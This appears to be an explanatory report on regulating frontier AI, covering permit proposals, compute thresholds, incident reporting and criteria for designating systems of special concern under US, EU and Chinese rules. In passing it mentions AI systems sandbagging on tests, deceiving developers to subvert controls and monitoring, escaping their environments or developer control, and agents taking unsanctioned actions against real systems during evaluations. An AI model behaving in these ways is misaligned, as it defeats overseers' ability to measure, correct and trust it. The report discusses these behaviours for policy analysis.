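# Investigating and Reporting on Frontier AI Systems of Special Concern

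## Frontier models, permits and the place of an investigation

Some proposals for regulating advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would have government officials investigate the few AI systems that worry them most and report their findings. Such a report might determine whether a company may keep training, using or selling a system. It might also change what legislators and the public believe about the risks. The systems are *frontier models*, general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

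A model consists mostly of its *weights*, the numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model does its job well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computer chips can run the model and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A thief who copies the weights therefore has nearly everything needed to use the model, and a company that publishes them cannot take them back.

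Companies' *safeguards* for their models include training to refuse certain requests, filters on inputs and outputs, limits on who gets access, and computer security. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organization that tests AI models, reports that the safety policies of twelve companies follow much the same plan. Each company names capabilities that would pose severe risk and commits to stronger security and tighter controls on use if a model reaches them.

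*Internal use* is a developer's use of a model within the company, whether or not the model is later released. Staff may have the model write code or run experiments, which can give it access to the company's own computers, so things can go wrong even with no customer involved. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers*, a law firm's handbook on California's frontier AI law, says developers must assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, recommends that auditors examine internal deployment and how a company makes its safety decisions.

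### Training compute

Laws need a way to tell frontier models from the rest, and most use *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. Engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are roughly the model's weights, and a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more operations.

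Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26, operations. That is just over the threshold in California's law, which covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025). With 16 trillion tokens, the same model would take 9.6 × 10^25 operations and fall just short. Later modifications could still push it over the threshold, because California also counts the compute a developer uses for them.

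The formula is rough. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, only that fraction should be counted. More seriously, compute measures the effort put into a model, not its ability. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that legal definitions based on compute may not last, since new designs get more out of each operation. A fixed threshold can miss a dangerous model trained with little compute. Compute is still useful as a first filter because a developer can calculate it before the model exists.

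### What a permit adds to a duty of transparency

Governor Newsom of California signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and Governor Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act on December 19, with amendments that bring it closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Both laws address catastrophic risk. The text published by the New York State Senate defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

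These are transparency laws. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted in its July analysis of SB 53 that developers would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on each released model, but that the bill did "not prescribe any particular standards" for the protocols. By September the bill's main duties applied to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and the committee called its approach "very light-touch."

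A *permit* is official permission that a developer must have before training, using or releasing a system. Permit laws and transparency laws have different effects when a developer and an official disagree. Suppose a company truthfully reports that its new model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and that it considers its filters good enough. Under a transparency law, the company has made the required disclosure and can go ahead. An official who thinks the filters are poor can say so or look for another legal ground to object. Under a permit law, the company must wait until the official is satisfied.

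A permit requirement gives a company a strong reason to answer an investigator's questions when the release of its model depends on the answers. Without a permit requirement, the investigator needs some other power to get answers. Most objections to permits arise because officials who are slow, badly informed or hostile to the company would have the same leverage.

AI companies disagree about how much of this leverage government should have. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, contrasts two proposals. Under OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026, the federal evaluator could not block a deployment. Anthropic proposed a regime modeled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment.

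A regulator also has to choose when to act, and there are four main points at which it could.

- **Before training.** There is no model to steal and none that could cause harm. There is also nothing to test, so the regulator has only the developer's plans and forecasts to go on.
- **Before internal use.** Officials can test the model before staff connect it to the company's systems. A permit that applies only at release misses this point entirely.
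- **Before release.** The regulator can draw on finished tests and on whatever the company learned from using the model itself. Any harm from internal use may already have happened.
- **After an incident.** There is now evidence of what a system did, and not just of what it might do. But the regulator has to hear about it. The EU's AI Act makes providers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents "without undue delay," a duty that Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* values because it reaches dangers that regulators would otherwise know nothing about.

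### A permit system on paper

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, drafted two full versions of a permit system as model legislation for lawmakers to borrow from. In *Model Legislation* (2025), CAIP called the 2025 version "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was then discussing. The group ran short of money soon afterward and, according to its website, stopped most of its work in June 2025.

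The later text is the Responsible AI Act of 2025. According to the Center for AI Policy's summary (2025), the act exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who build narrow systems with limited applications. Other developers must hire independent auditors to certify that their safeguards are enough to prevent a catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, reviews the audit and can demand more safeguards before it issues a deployment permit. The act also sets security standards for AI data centers and makes developers liable for certain harms. In an emergency, the government may intervene under set procedures, which include compensation for innocent parties.

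A spending threshold is easy for a company's accountants to check. But as chips get cheaper, $1 billion buys more compute, so a model of a given size can fall outside the law just because it was trained later. A compute threshold does not have this problem, though both kinds of threshold become less effective as training methods improve.

The 2024 version, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, was broader and relied much more on officials. Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) announced it with a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and a set of risk levels. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *RTFB*, went through the text section by section and quoted its definitions. It sorted systems into four tiers:

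| Tier | What puts a system there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | No capability likely to pose major security risks; initially, under 10^24 operations in the final training run | No restrictions |
| Medium concern | A small chance of acquiring such a capability; initially, 10^24 operations or more | The developer registers its training plan and tests the system every month |
| High concern | At least one capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment |
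| Extremely high concern | The agency writes the definition within 12 months of passage | The agency writes the deployment requirements within 30 months |

The compute threshold for medium concern was low. A model with ten billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens of text would cross it, and that model is a hundred times smaller than the one in the example above. Systems that crossed the threshold were also judged on performance. If one scored 80% on any of several listed benchmarks, it counted as high concern, and its developer had to stop training and report.

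The permits covered much more of a model's life than the deployment permit that CAIP describes in its 2025 summary. An applicant for a training permit had to state the system's expected maximum capabilities, explain why they were safe, and forecast how the system's abilities would develop during training. It also needed a plan for halting if the forecasts proved wrong. Possessing the weights required a separate permit, which gave the agency some authority over a model that the company kept to itself. Three of the agency's judges, chosen at random and helped by private technical evaluators, were to decide each application within 60 days. A rejected company could go to an appeals board and then to the courts. In an emergency, the President could suspend permits, seize weights or halt frontier AI work generally for up to a year, and for longer with the consent of Congress.

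Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the plan an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint," meaning censorship in advance. thezvi thought this was a false alarm, but he had a narrower worry. The agency would score each application partly on the applicant's reputation and resources, so a company could follow every rule and still be refused because officials disliked it. He saw no easy fix, since a developer determined to evade fixed rules would probably succeed. He also thought the appeals process guarded against the wrong mistake. It gave a company several chances to reverse a refusal, when the worst mistake would be to approve a dangerous system. Jules Robins, another reader whose comments he printed, pointed out that a second official in the agency would have legal standing to challenge its head for not being cautious enough, which would be one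 check on that mistake.

As these accounts describe them, neither design leaves much room for investigating a single system. Under the 2025 act, private auditors examine the system and officials read the audit. A team of government experts also tracks trends in AI and informs other agencies, which is closer to market analysis than to an investigation. The 2024 act had developers report their monthly test results and the agency send Congress a yearly report with statistics. Those reports could show how many permits the agency had refused, but they would be a poor guide to whether a particular model had deceived its testers. An official who suspected deception would have to investigate within the 60 days of a permit application or outside the permit process.

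The campaign group ControlAI proposes a different permit system. It would license the developers themselves, in three tiers, with oversight before, during and after development. It would also ban some capabilities, including unauthorized replication.

### Where governments already require approval

China has the clearest legal requirement for official clearance before release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which DataGuidance lists with three other Chinese rules on algorithms and synthetic content, took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a service able to shape opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Although this is formally a registration requirement, in practice officials examine the service and the launch waits until they finish. In mid-2025 Transformer's *The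 moratorium fight continues* relayed reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China had stalled Apple's planned AI launch with Alibaba amid trade tensions with the United States. If those reports are right, the clearance process was being used for something other than its intended purpose. The Measures do not apply to companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, so internal use needs no clearance under them.

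Under the EU's AI Act, "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, must meet set requirements before they go on the market. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, conduct adversarial testing and report incidents, according to WashU Law's *Comprehensive Schemes*. The EU can investigate these providers, but the Act does not require them to get a permit before releasing such a model.

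No statute in the United States requires a permit for a frontier model. Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI development, and the main federal draft of 2026 relies on transparency and verification instead of approval before deployment, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The FRONTIER Act would use private verifiers licensed by the government. It was still in a House committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page.

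CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the Trump administration set out to remove rules that it thought would slow American companies in the race with China. Then in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. In June, Executive Order 14409 set up what Roll Call described as voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. By August the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was calling the result "a de facto licensing regime." It conceded that no single step had created this regime, but OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and officials had used export controls on Anthropic. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote that month that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." Both groups want legislation and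 have reason to stress the disorder. Even so, a company that holds back a model because officials asked it to is in much the same position as a company without a permit, except that it has no written standard to meet.

### Special concern

From here on, a *system of special concern* is a frontier system that an authority has singled out, on stated grounds, for closer scrutiny than other frontier systems receive. No law uses the phrase in this sense. The definition excludes models that officials hold back without ever giving reasons. It also excludes CAIP's high-concern tier, which covered every model at or near the frontier, whether or not anything about it was alarming. CAIP's tier of extremely high concern is closer to this definition, but CAIP left it to the agency to define that tier.

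Someone has to decide what about a system, or its developer's conduct, should single it out for investigation. Someone must also decide what investigators need to be able to see and whom they can compel to answer. Once the investigators have written their report, officials must decide how it should affect the developer's permit and what the public is told.

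## What could mark a system as being of special concern

Officials could single out a frontier system because of the computing used to train it, what tests show it can do, how it has behaved, how well its developer guards it, what has already gone wrong, how people use it, or who built it. These criteria pick out different systems, and officials can apply some much earlier than others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, points out that officials can assess training compute before a model exists, but can get test results only once it exists and see its effects on the public only once people use it.

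They also ask whether outsiders can check the measurement. An earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. This led to widespread "null compliance," in which companies publish nothing and outsiders can't tell whether they were required to publish.

### Training compute and spending

The FRONTIER Act defines the models it covers by compute. In the text on the website of Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, a *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other substantial modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A *foundation model* is one that is trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output," adaptable to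 many distinct tasks, and available or in use in interstate or foreign commerce.

The bill then sorts developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including those of their affiliates. To count as *large*, a frontier developer must have had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. To count as *very large*, it must have had gross revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

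A company's spending shows the size of its AI effort, but not which of its models deserves a closer look. Spending figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

A compute threshold also goes out of date quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI research, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 13 each year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

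If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability fell just as fast, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26 ÷ 13, or about 7.7 × 10^24, in a year. In two years it would take about 5.9 × 10^23, which is 1/169 of the threshold.

That is probably too fast, because Roodman and Bye measured the cost of using models, not of training them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that prices also fall because of better hardware, changes in pricing, and extra training that makes a model cheaper to run. A model that is cheap to use may therefore have taken more training compute than an expensive one. The paper cites a study of 231 language models, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of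 2-fold to 6-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds a median of about 10-fold a year, but calls the method "quite unreliable."

| If the compute needed falls each year by a factor of | After one year, an ability that took 10^26 takes | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 13 | 7.7 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

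Even at the slower rate, a developer could stay well under the threshold after one year and still match a model the law was written to cover.

A fixed compute threshold covers more and more ordinary models over time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer that now uses a twenty-fifth of the leader's compute will in two years use as much as the leader does today. The FRONTIER Act would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the threshold by regulation, and would require the official to consider doing so at least every two years. The official could not lower it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the threshold has to come down if developers become able to train catastrophically dangerous models below it, which under this bill would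 take another act of Congress.

Developers can also design their products to avoid a compute threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a company that trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold and never sells it. Instead, the company uses the teacher to train a smaller model, a technique called distillation, and sells the smaller model, which stays below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act closes part of this loophole, because any company that has trained a model above the threshold is a frontier developer, whether or not it sells the model. But the Act's definition of a frontier model does not mention compute used to train a teacher, so the smaller model could fall outside the law.

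Another way to get around a training threshold is to use more *inference*, the computing that a finished model does when it answers a question or carries out a task. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that enough inference could raise a model below the threshold to the level of models above it, though many current techniques plateau. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold rules and found that none attaches any duty to inference.

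### Measured dangerous capability

Tests of dangerous capabilities are a more direct measure of what officials care about. A test might measure how much a model helps a novice with the steps of making a pathogen, or check whether the model can break into a well-defended network. Officials need to know which harms count before they can choose the tests.

The FRONTIER Act's answer is its definition of *catastrophic risk*. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it, from a single incident. The risk must be "foreseeable and material," and it must be that the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to that harm. The incident must also involve the model in at least one of these ways:

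- It gives help "that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight or intervention, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense) if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill excludes risks from information that a model outputs if substantially similar information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices does not count toward the $1 billion, because the bill excludes loss of equity value from "property".

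The exclusion for public information keeps a model from counting as dangerous just because it can recite a textbook. Its wording also stops a developer from citing a rival's chatbot as the public source. The clause on weapons is looser because it leaves open whether help that anyone can get from a downloadable model is already "publicly available," and a company could argue that it is.

Tests can overestimate or underestimate how dangerous a model is. A model may do well on written questions about virology but be of little use in a laboratory, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. Underestimating the danger is worse. Testers who give a model too little time or too few tools can miss what it could do for a determined user. A developer that wants a low score can test half-heartedly, and a model might itself hold back, which researchers call sandbagging. *Frontier AI Auditing*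 adds that a system trained on specialized data can be dangerous in one area and still score poorly on general benchmarks.

It also matters whether a law measures capability against a fixed danger or against other models. The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the most advanced general-purpose models, according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025). Under a relative test like this, a model can drop out of the category because its competitors improved, even if it can still help someone build a weapon.

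### Observed tendencies

A capability is what a model can do, and a tendency is what it does when given a choice. For example, a model that can write a convincing lie may never lie to its developer. Evidence on tendencies comes from tests and from logs of the model's real work, so some of it can exist before release, but at that stage the developer holds most of it.

The FRONTIER Act counts some deception as a *critical safety incident*, which the developer must report. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out does not count, because otherwise a company that looked hard for deception would have more incidents to report than one that never looked. The results of those evaluations should still inform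 decisions about whom to investigate, because an investigation is not a punishment and the results may give the earliest warning available.

Some evidence falls between a designed test and real use. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed 19 cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during ten evaluation runs meant to measure capability. It is hard to compare models using this figure without knowing how many chances the agents had to misbehave.

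Other measures are much easier to game. One of the tests in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) uses forced-choice questions about whether a model wants power, resources or survival. A developer could train a model to give reassuring answers without changing how it behaves when it runs code unsupervised. Tendencies can also look worse than they are, since an agent may overstep only because its instructions were vague. So officials should see the full record of what happened before treating a behavior as a ground for concern.

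### Weak safeguards and security

The same dashboard scored nine developers on how their models respond to harmful requests and related tests, with higher scores indicating safer models. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 73.5, and Mistral the lowest, 17.9. Scores ranged more widely on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, from 9.4 to 85.7. Outsiders can evidently measure some safeguards, which differ greatly between developers.

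But the compute threshold would have missed the lowest scorer. Schwab and colleagues report that, as of July 2026, Mistral's models fell below 10^26 operations on estimated compute. This might be fine, since weak safeguards matter only if a model can give useful help with something dangerous, such as building a weapon.

A developer can also tune a model to refuse the questions in a well-known test. In the dashboard, five of the nine developers got the top grade on direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm. Those grades are weak evidence of how their models would respond to the same requests if they were disguised.

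Computer security is harder to judge from outside. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but whether a thief could copy its weights depends on the company's networks and staff. Without inspecting these, officials would learn of weaknesses only after a theft.

### Past incidents

An incident gives officials evidence of something that happened, so they do not have to rely on forecasts. The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds: unauthorized access to, modification of, or theft of model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk that materialized; loss of control of a model; and the kind of deception described above. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had happened.

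If an authority uses incidents to choose targets, a developer with good monitoring will look worse than one with bad monitoring because it will find more incidents to report. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. They also note that American aviation reporting offers limited immunity from enforcement to encourage reports. An AI authority could similarly count a prompt, full report in the developer's favor.

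Companies can split or relabel events to keep them under the reporting threshold. According to a comparison summarized by Schwab and colleagues, the California and EU rules include no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. If a developer replaces a model a month after an incident, the concern should probably pass to the new model unless the developer can show that it fixed the cause.

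### Reach and released weights

The number of people who use a system is a rough guide to how many would suffer if it failed. The EU's AI Act lets regulators consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A company knows such figures only after release, and the developer of a downloadable model may never know them. A company that sells through resellers can also make its user base look small by counting only direct customers.

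Used alone, reach would send investigators to the most popular chatbots. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) combines it with other factors:

ECAR = C × A × R

ECAR ("effective compute-at-risk") multiplies a model's effective training compute (C) by its autonomy (A) and its reach (R), with A and R on scales from 0 to 1. A prototype that no customer can use has a reach of 0, so it would score 0 no matter how capable it is. To prevent this, the paper gives highly capable models a small minimum value for R. In a made-up example, a prototype with C = 2 × 10^26, A = 0.9 and a minimum R of 0.05 would score 9 × 10^24. A chatbot with a tenth of the compute, A = 0.1 and the widest reach in the sector (R = 1) would score 2 × 10^24. Without the minimum, the prototype would rank below the chatbot, so the ranking depends on what minimum someone chooses.

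Releasing a model's weights should be considered separately from other uses because the developer cannot undo it. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. If that lag holds, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model this year could be on home computers next year. Officials should therefore look for plans to release the weights of a very capable model, because waiting to see how widely people use it after release would be too late.

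### Internal use

A criterion that depends on release will miss a model that the developer keeps for itself, which may be its most powerful and least restricted. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often internally use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Staff may also let a model read private code, change experimental code or start training runs, which a customer's chatbot could not do.

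The gap arises in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But it defines deployment as release "outside the custody of the developer," and its ban applies only to deployment. A company could ignore the duty for years without penalty if it kept the model in its own custody. Officials also might not know whom to ask, and they could not demand information about a system until they had established that the law covers it, which requires that same information.

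California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper add that internal use may not begin on a particular day. Staff try a model on a few tasks, connect it to more tools and gradually come to depend on it. Defining the trigger by permissions would help. A rule could apply the first time a model gets permission to run code on production systems or launch a training run, since both events leave a record.

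The FRONTIER Act goes further than the 2025 bill. Large developers would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. Licensed verifiers would also examine internal use at the very large developers. But a company needs more than $50 million in revenue to count as large. A company that spent $20 billion of investors' money on a model for its own research, and sold almost nothing, would remain an ordinary frontier developer. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to report regularly on what the model was doing.

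### The developer's record

A company's history of missed deadlines or misleading safety claims is a reason to doubt its next assurance. This history is available before a new model exists, and officials can check much of it in their own files. However, a new company has no record to check, and a large company has had more chances to make mistakes.

Officials should also be careful about inferring risk from a company's size or type. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general thresholds based on the developer, because small organizations can build influential and possibly risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. A threshold based on staff numbers would exclude such a developer but include a huge manufacturer that was only trying out AI.

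A company with a bad record might move its work to a new subsidiary. The FRONTIER Act would make this harder by counting affiliates together and requiring privately held large developers to name everyone who owned 5% or more of the company or its predecessor in the past five years.

### Banning capabilities at any size

ControlAI would avoid some of the trouble with thresholds by banning certain capabilities outright. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for British policymakers, would require a license to train a model with more than 10^25 operations. The bans would apply even to models below the licensing thresholds. There are four:

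- **Superintelligence.** A system must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- **Unbounded AI.** Nobody may develop or deploy a system without a robust safety case, meaning a reasoned argument backed by evidence, about its capabilities of concern.
- **Environmental breakout.** A system must not escape its designated environment. It must not access outside systems or networks either, even with permission, if the regulator considers the access unsafe by design.
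- **AI improving AI.** AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems.

Banning capabilities is unusual. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions addressed what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. They conclude that enforcement in those places "waits on harm." A ban on capabilities could take effect earlier, and it would still apply if a developer found a cheaper way to train.

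The bans on AI improving AI and on superintelligence would be hard to apply. Read literally, the ban on AI improving AI would cover ordinary practice at the leading companies. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. The ban on superintelligence has no stated test. A regulator also cannot run a full set of evaluations on every small model to check whether a ban covers it. ControlAI's brief proposes licensing data centers that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second, which would give officials some view of smaller projects. A data center at that limit would need about three years to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations, so the license would cover operators too small to train such a model in a reasonable time.

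Evidence of breakout or unsupervised self-improvement would be an excellent reason to single out a system of any size. An investigation could help answer the separate question of whether to ban the capability.

### Five cases

The criteria disagree most clearly when applied to particular systems. Suppose that an American authority is considering these five:

- a very large research prototype that only the developer's staff use
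- a cheap new model that matches last year's best
- a foreign model, close to the frontier, whose weights anyone can download
- a model that designs proteins and does little else
- a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users and middling abilities

| Criterion | Research prototype | Cheap model | Foreign downloadable model | Narrow biology model | Popular chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 | Yes | Probably not | Hard to verify | No | Possibly |
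| Dangerous capability | Likely, but only the developer can test | Same as last year's best | Anyone can test | Possible, but general tests miss it | Low |
| Observed tendencies | In company logs only | Outsiders can test | Outsiders can test | Little to observe | Well known from use |
| Safeguards and security | Often reduced for staff | Varies | Users can remove safeguards | Depends on who gets access | Outsiders can test safeguards |
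| Past incident | Known only if reported | None yet | Hard to trace | None known | Many small ones |
| Reach and use | No customers, deep internal access | May spread fast | Wide and irreversible | Few specialists | Very wide |
| Developer's record | Available | May be a new company | Hard to check from abroad | Often no record on AI safety | Long |
| Special concern? | Yes, if tests or logs are alarming or missing | Yes, if last year's best qualified and the danger remains | Yes, if capability is dangerous | Yes, if specialist tests show danger | No, on these facts |

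Compute is a misleading or uninformative sign of special concern in most of these columns. It may flag the chatbot, but it misses the cheap model and the biology model. Reach is a worse sign because it ranks the chatbot first and the prototype last.

ESM3, a protein-design model, is a real counterpart to the biology case. It was trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's compute threshold and a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still designate ESM3, because EU law lets it decide on grounds other than compute. The FRONTIER Act has no such provision, and a protein model might also fail its requirement of general output.

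Whether a cheap model that matches last year's best is of special concern depends on what has changed since then. If last year's model was of concern because it could find flaws in common software, and the software's owners have since fixed those flaws, an equally capable model may be tolerable. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen does not go out of date in this way, so a model that provides it may still be of concern.

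### A cheap screen, then judgment

No row of the table has an acceptable answer in every column, which suggests using a two-stage test.

1. An authority can examine only a few systems closely.
2. It therefore needs a cheap way to decide where to look, preferably one that developers can apply to themselves before training.
3. Training compute meets that need better than the alternatives, but it is a poor measure of danger.
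4. Tests, logs and incident reports are better evidence of danger, but they arrive later, cost more and often require the developer's cooperation.
5. Each of these kinds of evidence, taken alone, misses some dangerous systems or catches some harmless ones.
6. So the authority should use compute to decide whom to question, and then judge the answers on several grounds together.

Most of the premises are easy to support. On the first, Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that just reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. They also conclude that compute, if used at all, may work best as an initial filter. American banking law similarly gives extra scrutiny to banks with at least $250 billion in assets.

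The argument is weakest in the step to its conclusion, because a screen helps only if it catches dangerous systems, and officials cannot later judge a system they never see. Two of the five systems above would probably fall below the compute threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for sorting AI systems into tiers, sensibly suggests that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling," so a large training run guarantees some scrutiny and a small one does not guarantee exemption. In practice, this would require a second route to review, so that a specialist test result, an incident or a credible tip could bring a smaller system before the authority. Somebody would then have to monitor systems below the threshold, which makes the scheme more expensive than using a compute threshold alone.

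The grounds also need a rule for combining them. MAIAM puts a system in the highest tier that any one of its four measures indicates. If reach were one of those measures, popularity alone could put a chatbot in a high tier. ECAR multiplies its factors, so a zero on one cancels an alarming result on another. A better rule would require evidence of dangerous capability or dangerous behavior. Weak security, wide reach, deep internal access or a bad record would make the case more urgent but could not establish it alone. A developer might avoid producing evidence of danger by leaving a huge model untested, so the lack of credible tests on a model above the compute threshold should also count as a ground.

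Critics can say that this approach invites arbitrary decisions, because an official who dislikes a company can always find one of the seven criteria that fits. thezvi raised this worry about scoring applicants on their reputation, and the American releases held back in 2026 on "unspecified criteria" suggest that it is realistic. The rule just described removes part of the danger, since a poor reputation would never be enough. Officials would also have to name the evidence and show that they treated similar systems alike. A court or a rival company can examine a claim that a model completed a hacking test much more easily than a claim that a developer seems irresponsible.

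This does not remove discretion, because officials would still decide how alarming a result has to be. But setting a numerical threshold also requires discretion, and the threshold is arbitrary. A threshold of 10^26 operations treats models trained with 9.9 × 10^25 and 1.01 × 10^26 operations differently even if they have the same abilities.

Developers also object that they need to know the rules before they invest. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, promised them "clear rules of the road," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His co-sponsor Scott Franklin said the bill covers only a "handful of companies." The two-stage test keeps much of this clarity. A company can work out before training whether it will pass the compute screen, and the authority can publish the tests it will use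 at the second stage. Most large developers already run similar tests under their own safety policies, so they could usually anticipate a finding of special concern.

The FRONTIER Act also depends on judgment. Its verifiers would have to decide whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and no company can calculate that in advance. Perfect predictability would also be undesirable, because a company that knows the exact threshold can design a model to fall just below it.

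The objection is strongest for small developers. A university group with a protein model would have no reason to expect a frontier AI authority to contact it, and might not have a lawyer to help it respond. The authority could limit the second route to a short published list of dangers, such as help with pandemic pathogens, and offer to run the test itself. Some small groups would still be surprised, which is a real drawback, but a compute threshold low enough to warn them all would also cover thousands of harmless models.

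## How a system is designated, and by whom

A *designation* is the formal decision that a system belongs to a category with its own rules. Even well-chosen criteria are of little use if a company cannot find out which criterion its model met, or if nobody can check whether officials applied the criteria fairly. A designation procedure therefore has to specify who decides, what prompts a review, and how strong the evidence must be. The developer also needs notice of the decision, a chance to respond, and a way to have the designation removed if the facts change.

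In 2026, the European Union and the United States each had a procedure for designating AI models, and the two had little in common. The EU has also run a public procedure for designating dangerous chemicals since 2008.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a category for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk." Under *Article 51*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities," or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

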